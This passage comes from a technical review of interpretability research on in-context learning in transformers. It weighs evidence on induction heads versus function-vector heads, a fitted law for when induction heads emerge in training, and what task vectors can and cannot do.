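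The token-loss difference depends on how a transformer is built. In *How Depth Growth and Looping Shape In-Context Learning in Language Models*, Kapl, Maile and colleagues (2026) compared three models that each apply 36 layers and were trained on the same 100 billion tokens. One was an ordinary transformer with 3 billion parameters. Another started shallow and grew by duplicating blocks of its own layers, and the last ran one block of eight layers twice. The grown and looped models both had a larger token-loss difference than the ordinary one, but they predicted early tokens worse. The grown model caught up only at around position 1,000 and the looped model never did, so at position 500 both scored better than the ordinary model even though their predictions were worse.

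### Errors that follow from the mechanism

An induction head copies whatever followed the current token earlier in the text, so it should make predictions worse when the text continues differently. Olsson and colleagues found an example in the opening of *Harry Potter* by comparing a model's loss on each token just before and just after the phase change. Most of the changes were on repeated text. The model got much better at finishing the name in "The Dursleys", which appears several times. It got worse at the first "Mrs Potter", because "Dursley" had followed both earlier uses of "Mrs" and the model now predicted it again.

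A good account of a mechanism ought to predict this kind of specific mistake, but Olsson and colleagues found it by looking through the losses. They illustrate it with one passage and don't measure how often such mistakes happen.

Elhage and colleagues had worked in the opposite direction in one-layer models, from the weights to the mistakes. The mistakes arise because where a head attends is separate from what it then promotes. Suppose a head attends to "keep" from both "in" and "at", and then promotes both "mind" and "bay". It will help predict "keep in mind" and "keep at bay", but it must also raise the probability of "keep in bay" and "keep at mind". Elhage and colleagues identified many such errors from the weights, though they did not work out how much the errors hurt the model's overall performance.

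### What the smeared-key prediction is worth

Olsson and colleagues very probably worked out the reasoning behind the smeared-key prediction before they trained the models, though no dated record shows that they had made the prediction by then. The premise about two layers was on record eleven weeks before the paper came out, and it is hard to see why they would have chosen such an odd change to the keys without the hypothesis already in mind.

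The prediction follows from one fact about the mechanism, that a key must carry information about the previous token. Nothing was fitted to earlier results.

Olsson and colleagues predicted a rise in the one-layer model, but not how large it would be or after how many tokens it would come, though later researchers have tried to express the timing as a formula. They said only that the phase change "might" come earlier in deeper models, so finding no change in the two-layer model would hardly have counted against them. The one-layer prediction was riskier, because that model could easily have shown no rise.

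The smeared-key models were new, and their architecture was not used to develop the hypothesis. They were otherwise similar to the small models, with the same width and number of heads per layer, so they are a fair test of the account in small models but weak evidence about a model with 40 layers.

The prediction's advantage is largest over a forecast based on behavior alone. Every one-layer model that Olsson and colleagues had trained the ordinary way lacked the rise, so a behavioral forecast would have been that the next one would too. Smeared keys add one learned number per head, or 12 in a one-layer model whose table of token vectors alone holds about 50 million, so the size of the change gave no reason to expect an effect. Someone who knew what an induction head needs had good reason to expect the rise, and it appeared.

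## Extending the induction-head account to large models

The smeared-key experiment used models with one or two layers, but Olsson and colleagues extended their strong claim, that induction heads might supply most in-context learning, to transformers of any size. They proposed that, beyond literal copying, large models contain circuits that work like induction heads but match loosely, so the model can predict what comes next from an earlier passage that only resembles the current one.

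Olsson and colleagues based their case for large models mostly on finding that many of their measurements changed smoothly with model size. They called the evidence preliminary and indirect, and warned that it is harder to show in larger models that induction heads account for most in-context learning. Other researchers have since tested the claim on models that Olsson and colleagues did not study.

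### Tests before 2025

In *Rethinking the Role of Scale for In-Context Learning*, Bansal, Gopalakrishnan and colleagues (2022) studied OPT-66B, an open model with 66 billion parameters and 4,608 attention heads. Disabling each head in turn would have taken too much compute, so they used a single pass to estimate roughly how much the loss depends on each head, multiplying the head's output by the gradient of the loss with respect to that output. They then disabled the heads 10% at a time, starting with the least important, and tested the model on 14 language tasks with zero, one or five examples in the prompt. Average accuracy hardly changed until about 70% of the heads were disabled.

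The tasks therefore depend mostly on a minority of heads. Bansal and colleagues also found that a small set of heads scored highly on prefix matching and copying, and that this set overlapped to varying degrees with the heads their tasks depended on. They took this as support for Olsson and colleagues, but the support is weak because they never disabled the induction heads on their own. The remaining 30% is also nearly 1,400 heads, which leaves room for many mechanisms besides induction.

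Crosbie and Shutova (2024) ran the missing ablation on two open models, Llama-3-8B (1,024 heads) and InternLM2-20B (2,304 heads), in *Induction Heads as an Essential Mechanism for Pattern Matching in In-context Learning*. They ranked heads by prefix matching and replaced the outputs of the top 1% or 3% with averages. As a control, they disabled the same number of randomly chosen heads in the same layers. Half of their tasks asked the model to label abstract patterns. In one, a four-letter sequence is "Foo" if it repeats two letters, as in X H X H, and "Bar" if it is random. In another, the model assigns one of four labels to a pair of words, such as a fruit followed by an animal.

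| Model and task | Accuracy with all heads | Top 1% of induction heads disabled | Random 1% disabled | Top 3% of induction heads disabled | Random 3% disabled |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3-8B, letter repetition, 10 examples | 91.3% | 59.7% | 85.9% | 51.5% | 79.7% |
| Llama-3-8B, word pairs, 20 examples | 78.3% | 55.2% | 76.5% | 40.8% | 71.4% |
| InternLM2-20B, letter repetition, 10 examples | 88.1% | 73.4% | 86.9% | 72.5% | 84.1% |
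| InternLM2-20B, word pairs, 20 examples | 77.3% | 67.9% | 76.8% | 41.3% | 73.1% |

Guessing gives 50% accuracy on the letter task, so Llama-3-8B lost nearly all its ability on that task when about 31 heads were disabled. On ordinary language tasks, Crosbie and Shutova measured how much ten examples improved accuracy over none. Disabling 1% of induction heads in Llama-3-8B cut that improvement by 63.8% for recognizing subjective sentences, compared with 11.8% when random heads were disabled.

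They also left the heads in place and blocked them only from attending to tokens that had followed earlier tokens similar to the current one. On the abstract tasks, this usually did about as much damage as disabling the heads. It did more damage in InternLM2-20B, where blocking 3% of heads this way reduced letter-repetition accuracy to 61.2%, compared with 72.5% when the same heads were disabled. Perhaps a head that cannot attend to the right place writes misleading output, which does more harm than the uninformative average output used to disable it.

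By 2024, the claim about induction heads had passed a fairly demanding test in two models much larger than those in which Olsson and colleagues had run ablations. Crosbie and Shutova noted that their experiments could not show whether induction heads were the only mechanism involved, and they did not check what else the disabled heads did.

### The exclusion control

Yin and Steinhardt compared induction heads with function-vector heads in 12 models: seven Pythia models of 70 million to 6.9 billion parameters, four GPT-2 models, and the 7-billion-parameter Llama 2. They used 26 tasks to find the function-vector heads and 19 others to measure few-shot accuracy. They used mean ablation to disable the top 1% to 20% of a model's heads in either the induction or the function-vector ranking, and compared the drop in accuracy with the drop from disabling random heads.

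At first, both kinds of head seemed to matter. Yin and Steinhardt found that disabling function-vector heads hurt accuracy most, but that disabling induction heads still hurt more than disabling random ones, as Crosbie and Shutova had found. The gap between function-vector heads and induction heads shrank as Yin and Steinhardt disabled more heads.

The induction and function-vector rankings share few heads at the very top. In seven of the 12 models, the top 2% of the two lists had no heads in common, and in the rest the overlap was 5% to 15%. The lists are much more alike further down, because function-vector heads typically sit around the 90th to 95th percentile for induction. For example, in a model with 1,024 heads, a function-vector head at the 92nd percentile for induction ranks about 82nd on the induction list. Disabling the top 5% of induction heads (51 heads) leaves it intact, but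 disabling the top 10% (102 heads) removes it too. An experimenter would then attribute the damage from losing that head to induction.

In Yin and Steinhardt's exclusion control, the experimenter disables one type of head while sparing the strongest heads of the other type. To disable 102 induction heads, the experimenter goes down the list of heads ranked by induction strength, skipping the 20 strongest function-vector heads, until 102 are disabled. When function-vector heads are the target, the experimenter skips the 20 strongest induction heads in the same way.

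In models with more than 1 billion parameters, Yin and Steinhardt found that disabling induction heads reduced few-shot accuracy about as much as disabling random heads, once they controlled for overlap with function-vector heads. Disabling function-vector heads still reduced accuracy sharply. Earlier ablations correctly showed that accuracy falls when a model loses its top induction heads, but in Yin and Steinhardt's models most of the fall came from heads that also carried function vectors.

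One objection is that the comparison favored function-vector heads. A head's function-vector score measures how much it helps a model answer few-shot prompts correctly, whereas its induction score only measures attention on random tokens. Heads chosen by function-vector score were therefore likely to matter more for few-shot accuracy, even on new tasks. This objection weakens the evidence for function-vector heads, but it does not affect the evidence against induction heads, which came from comparing them with random heads.

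The control could also understate the role of induction. If a head acts as both an induction head and a function-vector head, and helps with few-shot prompts because of its induction behavior, the control leaves it in place and its contribution isn't counted toward induction. The experiment therefore measures what pure induction heads add while the mixed heads are still working. Yin and Steinhardt would reply that function-vector heads pass the same test, since removing those with low induction scores still substantially hurts performance.

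It is less clear that the overlap explains Crosbie and Shutova's results. Their first large drop in Llama-3-8B, 32 points, came from disabling only about ten heads. If the overlap there was like that in Yin and Steinhardt's models, one or two of the ten were function-vector heads, and those would have to be unusually important to account for most of the drop.

The difference between the tasks is probably part of the explanation. In the abstract tasks, every possible answer ("Foo" or "Bar") already appears in the prompt, so a head can produce the right answer by finding a similar earlier example and copying its label. Many of Yin and Steinhardt's tasks, such as translating English words into German, require a word that is not in the prompt.

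Two other papers fit this reading. *A circuit for predicting hierarchical structure in-context in Large Language Models* (2025) tested models on predicting synthetic token sequences. Disabling all induction heads left models with 0.5 and 1.5 billion parameters at chance and a 3-billion-parameter model only somewhat above it. Disabling the same number of other heads had little effect. *In-Context Learning Beyond Copying* (2025) trained a model, HAPAX, with selected tokens masked so that it learned much less copying. HAPAX did worse on extractive tasks, where the answer appears in the prompt, but still learned abstractive ones, where the model must generate the answer.

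Function-vector heads are not a uniform group either. *Function-Vector Heads Are Two Populations* (2026) picked candidates by how strongly they respond to the example labels and found that some, which it calls cancellers, work against the right answer. Zeroing the cancellers raised accuracy by 2.4 to 6.8 percentage points across two families of rules in three Pythia models. Disabling such a mixed group shows only the net effect. Yin and Steinhardt probably avoided most cancellers, since their ranking favors heads that raise the probability of the right answer.

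### The gap between the two kinds of head at different sizes

Induction heads and function-vector heads had similar effects on few-shot accuracy in Pythia-70m, the smallest model Yin and Steinhardt tested. As models got larger, function-vector heads mattered more relative to induction heads, and the gap was widest in the largest models, at around 7 billion parameters. This is the strongest evidence against the 2022 extrapolation, which depended on a mechanism dominant in small models staying dominant in large ones.

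Pythia-70m is an unreliable end point for a trend. It has only 48 heads, so the top 2% is a single head, and Yin and Steinhardt suggest that the model may be too small for function-vector heads to develop at all. The trend matters most in the larger models, where induction heads with the control had no more effect than random ones.

The heads' scores alone would not have revealed this trend. The strongest induction scores are about as high in large models as in small ones, and function-vector scores show no clear trend with size. Function-vector scores are highest in Pythia models of 1 and 1.4 billion parameters and very low in Llama 2. Yin and Steinhardt suspect that head size plays a part, because those two Pythia models have large heads for their parameter counts. A researcher who scored every head in a small and a medium model, without disabling any, would have had no reason to expect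 function-vector heads to become more important relative to induction heads, and would have the same difficulty forecasting a still larger model.

The trend also depends on how a model is built. Kapl and colleagues, whose 3-billion-parameter models were discussed above, repeated the exclusion control on an ordinary transformer, a grown one and a looped one. In all three, disabling function-vector heads hurt few-shot performance more than disabling induction heads. But disabling a large share of the induction heads hurt the grown and looped models more than the ordinary one.

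A plausible reason for the grown model is that growing it from four layers to 36 also duplicated its induction heads. Ten of its 12 strongest induction heads descended from two heads in the original four layers. But Kapl and colleagues trained each model only once, so some of the difference between the three models could be luck.

### Why the token-loss difference gives another answer

Yin and Steinhardt ran the same ablations on ordinary text and measured the token-loss difference. In models with more than 345 million parameters, disabling induction heads reduced this difference more than disabling function-vector heads did, the opposite of the result for few-shot accuracy. The gap between the two effects shrank as models grew. In models with fewer than 160 million parameters, disabling either kind of head had no more effect than disabling random heads.

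The small-model result seems to conflict with the 2022 ablations, in which induction heads accounted for almost all of the token-loss difference. But the 2022 models had no MLPs, and Olsson and colleagues froze the other heads' attention patterns, so the experiments differ in more than one way.

The reversal arises because the measure cancels out any damage that is equal at positions 50 and 500. Kapl and colleagues recorded the damage at every position when they disabled 9% of the heads. Beyond the first few tokens, the damage from disabling function-vector heads was larger at early positions and then stayed roughly level. The damage from disabling induction heads kept growing with position, presumably because a longer text contains more earlier passages to copy from.

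Here is the same pattern with invented numbers:

| Heads disabled | Rise in loss at token 50 | Rise in loss at token 500 | Change in token-loss difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Function-vector heads | 0.30 | 0.32 | −0.02 |
| Induction heads | 0.05 | 0.15 | −0.10 |

The induction heads look five times as important as the function-vector heads when judged by the token-loss difference, but the function-vector heads are about twice as important when judged by how well the model predicts token 500.

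In Kapl and colleagues' ordinary transformer, function-vector heads mattered more for predicting later tokens. In the grown and looped models, induction heads became more important than function-vector heads as the text went on. The induction-head account therefore holds best for the improvement in predictions along a text, and it holds for the quality of late predictions only in some architectures.

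### Order of appearance in training

Yin and Steinhardt tracked induction heads and function-vector heads through eight training snapshots of the Pythia models. Induction heads appeared at around step 1,000 of 143,000. Function-vector heads appeared at around step 16,000 and kept strengthening until the end of training. Few-shot accuracy began to rise at about the time induction heads appeared and kept rising long after they had formed.

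Many individual heads scored highly on induction early in training, and then their induction scores fell while their function-vector scores rose. Yin and Steinhardt found no head that made the opposite change.

"Which Attention Heads Matter for In-Context Learning?" offers two conjectures about why some induction heads become function-vector heads during training, but not the reverse. The first is that induction heads are an early version of function-vector heads: a model learns the simple mechanism, then builds the better one out of it. This explains why induction comes first and why the change goes only one way, but it doesn't account for function-vector heads that never scored highly on induction. The second is that a function-vector head combines induction with some other mechanism, and its induction score falls only because it divides its attention among more functions. However, disabling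 function-vector heads with low induction scores still greatly harms in-context learning, which is hard to explain if those heads rely on induction.

Yin and Steinhardt prefer the first conjecture and propose testing it by removing induction heads during training and checking whether function-vector heads still develop. *In-Context Learning Beyond Copying* reports a similar experiment. Its HAPAX model was 66% less accurate than a normally trained model on a pure copying task, and the model's loss curve lacked the usual phase change, but it still learned abstractive tasks. This is evidence against induction being a necessary stage, though not conclusive, because the model could still copy to some extent.

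*In-Context Learning Amplifies a Latent Symbolic Circuit* (2026) is relevant to the second conjecture. It cites a finding that function-vector heads are largely the same as symbolic induction heads, which continue a pattern of abstract roles instead of literal tokens. In the pattern ABA, for example, the third item repeats the first, whatever the items are. If function vectors are just the output of these heads, adding a function vector by hand should make the heads unnecessary.

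The paper tested this in Gemma 2-2B, a small open model, with no examples in the prompt. Adding the vector raised accuracy from 1% to 86% on ABA patterns and from 11% to 89% on ABB patterns. With the symbolic induction heads disabled, accuracy stayed at 89% on ABB but dropped to 65% on ABA, so the vector fully replaced the heads' work on ABB but only partly on ABA.

### Stronger induction scores without greater dependence

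If induction heads drive few-shot learning, a model trained to have stronger ones should be better at it. Sabry and Belz (2025), in *Induction Signatures Are Not Enough*, tested this in models of 0.13, 0.5 and 1 billion parameters. They mixed short copying exercises into the training text, each made of 20 random tokens, a space, and the same 20 tokens again. About half of the training examples included an exercise at the start of training, and the share fell steadily to zero by the end. For each size, they also trained a control model on natural text alone for the same number of steps.

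At the two smaller sizes, induction heads appeared two or three layers earlier in the models that had seen snippets, but these models were no better on standard few-shot benchmarks. At 1 billion parameters, the model trained on natural text did best on the simple input-output tasks that Todd and colleagues had used to study function vectors. It also had more induction heads than the copying model (12 against 6), so the abstract's statement that the snippets reliably increase induction activity is too strong. The two smaller sizes provide cleaner evidence of stronger induction without better performance.

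Sabry and Belz then disabled the top 2% of induction heads in each layer and measured the percentage change in each model's score on the same simple tasks.

| Model size | Natural text: induction heads disabled | Natural text: random heads disabled | With copying snippets: induction heads disabled | With copying snippets: random heads disabled |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.13 billion | −22.6% | +17.0% | −4.9% | +7.3% |
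| 0.5 billion | −14.6% | −4.2% | −10.3% | +3.8% |
| 1 billion | −19.5% | −4.0% | −14.5% | −2.6% |

The paper concludes that natural-text models depend more on their induction heads, and that making a mechanism visible differs from making a model rely on it. The second point is sensible, but the table only weakly supports the first. After subtracting the effect of the random control, the natural-text model at 0.5 billion parameters lost 10.4% and the copying model lost 14.1%, which reverses the order. The random control also improved a model by 17%, which suggests a lot of noise.

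The choice of heads adds to the doubt. These models have 12 to 24 heads per layer, so the top 2% of a layer must mean one head, even in layers with no induction head. In the smallest natural-text model, only three of the 12 heads selected this way had a positive induction score. Sabry and Belz also did not exclude function-vector heads, so some of the damage could come from heads that act as both induction and function-vector heads.

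### Whether the 2022 claim failed

Olsson and colleagues defined in-context learning as loss that falls over the course of a text, and nobody has refuted their account under that definition. Induction heads affect the token-loss difference more than function-vector heads do in most of Yin and Steinhardt's models and in all three of Kapl and colleagues' 3-billion-parameter models. But Olsson and colleagues claimed that induction heads supply the majority of in-context learning, and the later ablations show only which kind of head matters more. They don't establish whether induction heads account for 60% of the difference in a large model or 20%.

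The claim failed for few-shot accuracy in the models above 1 billion parameters that Yin and Steinhardt tested, at least on their mixture of tasks. Olsson and colleagues measured falling loss in 2022, but their claim was broader. They wrote of "general in-context learning", expected their measure to correlate with few-shot tasks, and gave examples of induction heads at work on more abstract patterns. Crosbie and Shutova noted that the 2022 measure was falling loss and tested few-shot accuracy instead, which was a fair extension of the claim.

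The looser thesis, that something like an induction head drives few-shot learning, would hold if function-vector heads turn out to perform induction over abstract roles. The results from Gemma 2-2B are compatible with this for one rule out of two. But "similar to induction" can describe almost any head that uses earlier examples. Olsson and colleagues avoided this problem in 2022 by defining induction heads by their behavior on repeated random tokens, and heads chosen by that behavior did no better than randomly chosen heads.

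The claim does very well on the first of the five questions. It was published in March 2022, before any of these tests, and other people ran them. The tests also used new models and new tasks, which revealed the claim's weakness.

The claim about large models is weaker in how it was derived. It was based on the smoothness of several curves, none of which showed few-shot accuracy under ablation. The way an induction head copies does not imply that a model with 7 billion parameters will lack a better method for inferring a task.

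Predicting that induction heads account for "the majority" of in-context learning is better than predicting only the direction of their effect, because it specifies more than half. But Olsson and colleagues said only that induction heads "might" account for that much, so a smaller share would not contradict their claim.

A behavioral baseline is hard to construct because a model's inputs and outputs don't show which heads matter. The nearest equivalent is choosing heads at random. For the token-loss difference, choosing heads by induction score would have worked better than choosing at random in the models above 345 million parameters. For few-shot accuracy, the two methods would have done about equally well in every model above 1 billion parameters, once the function-vector heads were left intact.

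## Forecasting when induction heads appear in training

The smeared-key prediction did not specify when in training induction heads would appear. Olsson and colleagues reported that they appear in ordinary models between 2.5 and 5 billion tokens, but this window could be specific to Anthropic's training recipe, because all the models except those trained on books saw the same tokens in the same order.

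Aoyama, Wilcox and Schneider (2025), in *Predicting the Emergence of Induction Heads in Language Model Pretraining*, varied the training setup and looked for a formula that predicts, before training starts, when induction heads will appear. The error of such a formula can be measured, unlike that of most claims about induction heads.

### Dating the arrival of a head

In each training update, a model processes $B$ windows of text (the batch size), each $C$ tokens long (the context size), and its weights change once. An update therefore covers $B \times C$ tokens.

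Aoyama and colleagues trained GPT-2-style models from scratch on a billion tokens of English web text. Most had two layers and 50 million parameters. A full grid of settings would have taken too much compute, so they varied the context size from 4 to 2,048 at a batch size of 16, and the batch size from 4 to 512 at a context size of 1,024. They also trained models of 125 and 350 million parameters in seven settings each, and added six Pythia models of 70 million to 6.9 billion parameters, whose early training snapshots are public.

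For each snapshot, they scored every head on prefix matching and kept the highest score. Over training this score stays flat, climbs steeply and then levels off. They fitted three straight segments to the curve and took the point where the first two meet as the emergence point, so it marks the start of the climb. The spacing of their snapshots limits the precision of this estimate. They saved one every 10 million tokens between 10 and 100 million, and one every 100 million after that.

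Models with windows of 4, 8 or 16 tokens never developed induction heads. Some still had high scores because a head with only four tokens to look at puts a lot of attention on the right one by chance. In a simulation of random attention, a head with a 4-token window had to score 0.72 to stand out from chance. Aoyama and colleagues dropped these models, which left 35.

### The fitted law

They regressed the logarithm of the number of updates before emergence on the logarithms of batch size, context size and parameter count. Parameter count had no detectable effect, so they dropped it. Converted from updates to tokens, the law is

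$$N = e^{13.26}\, B^{0.63}\, C^{0.38}$$

where $N$ is the number of training tokens at emergence and $e^{13.26}$ is about 574,000. With 16 windows of 1,024 tokens, $16^{0.63}$ is about 5.7 and $1{,}024^{0.38}$ is about 13.9, which gives about 46 million tokens. Each update covers 16,384 tokens, so the heads should start to form after about 2,800 updates.

Both fitted exponents lie between 0, which would mean that heads form after a fixed number of tokens, and 1, which would mean that they form after a fixed number of updates. Doubling the batch size cuts the number of updates needed to form the heads by 23% but raises the number of tokens needed by 55%. Doubling the context size cuts updates by 35% and raises tokens by 30%.

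The result about model size is the most interesting because it would let someone train a small model to predict when induction heads will appear in a large one. The fitted exponent for parameter count was −0.003, with a 95% confidence interval from −0.130 to 0.125. A model 100 times larger could need anywhere from 45% fewer to 78% more updates, so the interval excludes a large effect but allows one approaching a factor of two. Aoyama and colleagues say the model sizes span more than three orders of magnitude, but 50 million to 7 billion parameters is a factor of 140, or about two orders of magnitude. Every model above 350 million parameters was a Pythia model, and all six had the same batch and context size.

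### What a correlation of 0.986 hides

Across the 35 models, the forecast and observed token counts correlate at 0.986, which is less impressive than it looks. Aoyama and colleagues trained six of their settings with two more random seeds, and their published averages allow a more direct comparison. The forecasts and ratios in this table are calculated from their figures, and one of the three runs averaged in each measurement was already used in the fit.

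| Batch size | Context size | Updates according to the law | Updates measured (mean of three seeds) | Measured ÷ law |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 16 | 64 | 15,600 | 20,300 | 1.30 |
| 16 | 256 | 6,610 | 6,730 | 1.02 |
| 16 | 1,024 | 2,800 | 3,210 | 1.15 |
| 16 | 2,048 | 1,820 | 2,870 | 1.58 |
| 128 | 1,024 | 1,300 | 971 | 0.75 |
| 512 | 1,024 | 776 | 813 | 1.05 |

These forecasts are decent, but one is off by more than half. Seed variation does not explain the error, because the three runs with 2,048-token windows agreed to within a few percent.

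Correlation is a poor test here because it ignores errors by a constant factor, so forecasts that were all half the true value would correlate perfectly with it. It also tends to be higher when the values span a wide range. The number of tokens is the number of updates times $B \times C$, and $B \times C$ varies 512-fold across the six rows. Converting to tokens multiplies the forecast and the measurement in each row by the same widely varying factor, which raises their correlation even if the forecasts are poor.

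A forecast that induction heads appear after 2,800 updates, whatever the settings, is off by a factor of seven in the first row and more than three in the last. Yet on a log scale, the token counts it implies for the six settings have a 0.98 correlation with the measured ones, the same correlation as the law's predictions.

Cross-validation is a fairer test. Aoyama and colleagues fitted the law to 28 models, forecast the other seven, and repeated this until they had held out every model once. The law explained between 77% and 93% of the variation in the held-out emergence points. The held-out models still came from the same families, and a held-out Pythia model will usually have had very similar models in the fitting set. This is therefore evidence that the law can interpolate between settings already tried.

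The exponents are less stable than the forecasts. When Aoyama and colleagues refitted the law to only the six settings in the table, separately for each seed, the exponent on batch size (in the version for updates) averaged −0.47 instead of −0.37. The three seeds agreed closely, so the change came mostly from the choice of settings. The settings used for the fit are therefore likely to matter when forecasting a run with a much larger batch.

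### The arrival of a circuit and the size of an ability

The law predicts when in training one head's attention pattern starts to sharpen, but not how well the model will perform on any task.

Aoyama and colleagues also measured the simplest behavior, correctly continuing a repeated string of random tokens, and found that accuracy rose after the prefix-matching score did. They fitted a separate law to this accuracy. When each update uses 16 windows of 1,024 tokens, that law predicts a rise at about 9,200 updates, roughly three times as many as for the attention pattern. At Pythia's much larger updates, the two laws' predictions differ by only about 15%. Part of the lag arises because accuracy stays at zero until the correct token ranks first, even if its rank has been improving.

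Continuing random strings is also a long way from few-shot accuracy, which in Pythia kept rising long after the induction heads had formed.

Models that form induction heads earlier don't always end up better. With the context size fixed at 1,024, raising the batch size from 4 to 512 generally made the heads emerge earlier, but the final loss on held-out text fell only until the batch size reached 64, then rose. Training was limited to a billion tokens, so larger batches meant fewer updates, and beyond some point the model got too few.

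### The law applied to Anthropic's models

The 2022 Anthropic models played no part in the fit, so they offer an outside check. What follows is arithmetic; neither paper makes the comparison. Those models processed about a million tokens per update in windows of 8,192 tokens, which is about 128 windows. The law gives

$$574{,}000 \times 128^{0.63} \times 8{,}192^{0.38} \approx 0.37 \text{ billion tokens}$$

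or about 360 updates. Olsson and colleagues observed the change between 2.5 and 5 billion tokens, seven to 13 times later. Against the 1 to 3 billion tokens they give for their small models, the law is still early by a factor of three to eight.

Some of this gap comes from differing definitions. The law predicts when the climb starts, while the Anthropic window runs from the start of the change to its end. The Pythia models give a rough idea of how much such choices matter. For their settings, the law predicts about 390 updates, whereas Yin and Steinhardt, who had only eight snapshots, estimated that induction heads appeared around step 1,000.

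Window length probably accounts for more. At 8,192 tokens, the Anthropic windows are four times longer than any in the fit. In the table, going from 1,024 to 2,048 tokens cut the measured number of updates by 11%, while the law predicts a 35% cut. Aoyama and colleagues suspect that beyond some length, a longer window delays the heads because there are more wrong places to attend to, and they say the law may hold only below that length. If windows beyond 1,024 tokens did not reduce the number of updates, the 971 updates measured at batch size 128 would come to about a billion tokens in Anthropic's setup. This reaches the lower edge of the range for the small models but falls well short of 2.5 billion.

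The law also has no term for the learning rate (how far each update moves the weights), which was the same in all the models Aoyama and colleagues trained themselves. The training text and the tokenizer, which splits text into tokens, probably differed too. With this many differences, a miss of this size doesn't refute the law within its range, but it does show that the correlation gives little assurance outside that range.

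### Data in which the heads never form

Induction heads won't form at any batch size if copying doesn't help predict the next token. Aoyama and colleagues used two numbers to describe how much copying helps. Frequency is the share of tokens that have already appeared in the window. Reliability is how often such a token is followed by the same token as before. In the sequence A B C D E F A B E F, four of the ten tokens are repeats, so the frequency is 0.4. Two of those four (the second A and the second E) are followed by the same token as the first time, so the reliability is 0.5.

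The researchers trained 60 models with 64-token windows on artificial text generated from the word-pair statistics of real text. They set by hand how often tokens recurred (frequency) and how often a recurring token had the same continuation as before (reliability). Induction heads failed to form when either was too low, but reliability mattered more than twice as much. Text with a frequency of 0.1 and a reliability of 0.5 contains exactly as many repeated pairs as text with the values swapped, yet heads formed only with the first. At a reliability of 0.1 they never formed, however often tokens recurred. This is expected from the mechanism, since a head that copies the earlier continuation would be wrong nine times out of ten.

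The boundary between success and failure fits a curve, $\text{reliability} = 0.156 \times \text{frequency}^{-0.378}$, but the curve doesn't carry over to real text. Aoyama and colleagues found that web text in 64-token windows has an average frequency of 0.17 and a reliability of only 0.07. At that frequency, the curve requires a reliability of about 0.30, or more than 0.20 after adjusting for the fact that they set the two numbers only in the second half of each artificial window. Yet models trained on the real text with 64-token windows did develop induction heads, probably because real repetition comes in clumps, such as a name that recurs through a paragraph, while the artificial text spread it evenly. Aoyama and colleagues leave open whether even spreading is a sensible imitation of language.

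Another experiment with real text kept the batch and context size fixed and varied the share of windows that contained any repeated pair. More repetition made the score climb more steeply but had no significant effect on when the climb began. When only 30% of windows had a repeated pair, no induction heads formed.

### What has to form first

Singh, Moskovitz and colleagues (2024), in *What needs to go right for an induction head?*, had already asked why induction heads form so suddenly. They trained two-layer, attention-only transformers on a small matching task. The model saw two images of handwritten characters, each with a random label, then had to label another image of one of the two characters. For a long stretch it guessed between the two labels and got 50% right, then accuracy jumped to nearly 100% as the induction heads formed.

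Their method, which they call clamping, fixes one part of the computation in its finished form from the first step of training, so the model has to learn only the rest. They found three parts that each formed smoothly when the other two were already in place: the previous-token head, the induction head's matching step and its copying step. Earlier work had mostly treated the copying as easy. A toy calculation shows why three smooth processes can together produce a sudden change. Suppose the model's success depends on the product $abc$, which should equal 1, and the loss is $\tfrac12(1-abc)^2$. Training then pushes $a$ upward with strength $(1-abc)\,bc$. If all three start at 0.1, this strength is about 0.01, but if $b$ and $c$ are already 1, it is 0.9, or 90 times greater. Each part therefore learns slowly while the others are small, and learning speeds up once all three have grown a little.

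Singh and colleagues used this to explain delays in the formation of induction heads. More kinds of character slowed only the matching, and more labels slowed only the copying. They observed the delays before explaining them, so this is an accommodation rather than a prediction. They suggest that a larger vocabulary may also make copying harder and so delay induction heads in language models. Aoyama and colleagues' fitted law has no term for vocabulary size, though they expect vocabulary size to affect when induction heads appear.

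*Mechanistic Data Attribution* (2026) traced which training samples contributed most to induction heads and found them spread evenly over training, with no burst before the heads appeared. The heads kept developing even when the experimenters masked 95% of the samples in the 100 steps when they normally emerge. The paper concludes that the model steadily accumulates what it needs and changes once it has seen enough, which may help explain why a simple count of training can predict when the heads appear.

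None of this determines the exponents 0.63 and 0.38. They came from a regression on training settings, and the same procedure would produce exponents for any skill a model acquires during training. A derivation would obtain the numbers from the circuit. *On the Emergence of Induction Heads for In-Context Learning* attempts one for its minimal two-layer model. Under simplifying assumptions, three of the model's parameters always emerge in the same order, and the time until all three have emerged grows with the square of the number of item-label pairs in the context.

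This is the opposite of the law, in which induction heads appear after fewer updates when the context is longer. The two are compatible because adding pairs to the minimal model mainly adds wrong positions to attend to, whereas a longer window of real text also provides more tokens per update and more repetition to learn from. The derivation accounts for only the first effect, and the other two are apparently larger in the range that Aoyama and colleagues studied.

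## Predicting which tasks a task vector cannot perform

Aoyama and colleagues' law gives a number but does not derive it from the circuit. In *Understanding Task Vectors in In-Context Learning*, Dong, Jiang and colleagues (2025) instead used a simplified model to derive which tasks a task vector should be unable to perform, then found the failure in a real language model. They did not predict how often the task vector would fail.

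Experiments in 2023 gave little evidence that task vectors cannot perform some tasks. Hendel and colleagues extracted task vectors from seven open models of 2.8 to 30 billion parameters. The vectors kept 80–90% of few-shot accuracy on average, but results varied a lot between tasks. The 7-billion-parameter LLaMA named a country's capital correctly 82% of the time with the vector and 80% with ordinary few-shot prompting, but it converted a letter to uppercase only 60% of the time with the vector, compared with 100% with few-shot prompting.

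Nearly all of these tasks mapped inputs to outputs in only one direction. Uppercasing and lowercasing were separate tasks, as were translating into French and translating from it. The clearest exception was antonyms, since "hot" should give "cold" and "cold" should give "hot", and there the vectors came within 10 percentage points of ordinary prompting in every model. Hendel and colleagues warned that more complex cases might need more than one vector, but they didn't say which cases.

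### One example blended from many

Dong and colleagues analyzed a transformer with no MLPs and with linear attention, which skips the step that turns attention scores into weights summing to 1. The model performs a simplified in-context learning task in which a matrix $W$ maps each input vector $x$ to an answer vector $y = Wx$. Each prompt contains $n$ input-answer pairs generated with a new random $W$, followed by one more input whose answer the model has to predict.

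Earlier theoretical work had shown that the best single layer of this kind estimates $W$ by multiplying each answer by its input and adding up the results:

$$W' \propto \sum_{i=1}^{n} y_i x_i^\top$$

Each term $y_i x_i^\top$ has rank one, so multiplying it by any vector gives a multiple of $y_i$. A sum of ten such terms can have rank up to ten, so ten examples can specify a much richer map than one can.

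Dong and colleagues imitated a real prompt by putting an empty slot between each input and its answer, where the arrow would go. They proved that the training loss has zero gradient at certain weights, so training could settle there. With those weights, the first layer joins each input to its answer and fills every empty slot with a weighted sum of all the examples. The weights of models they trained closely matched this structure.

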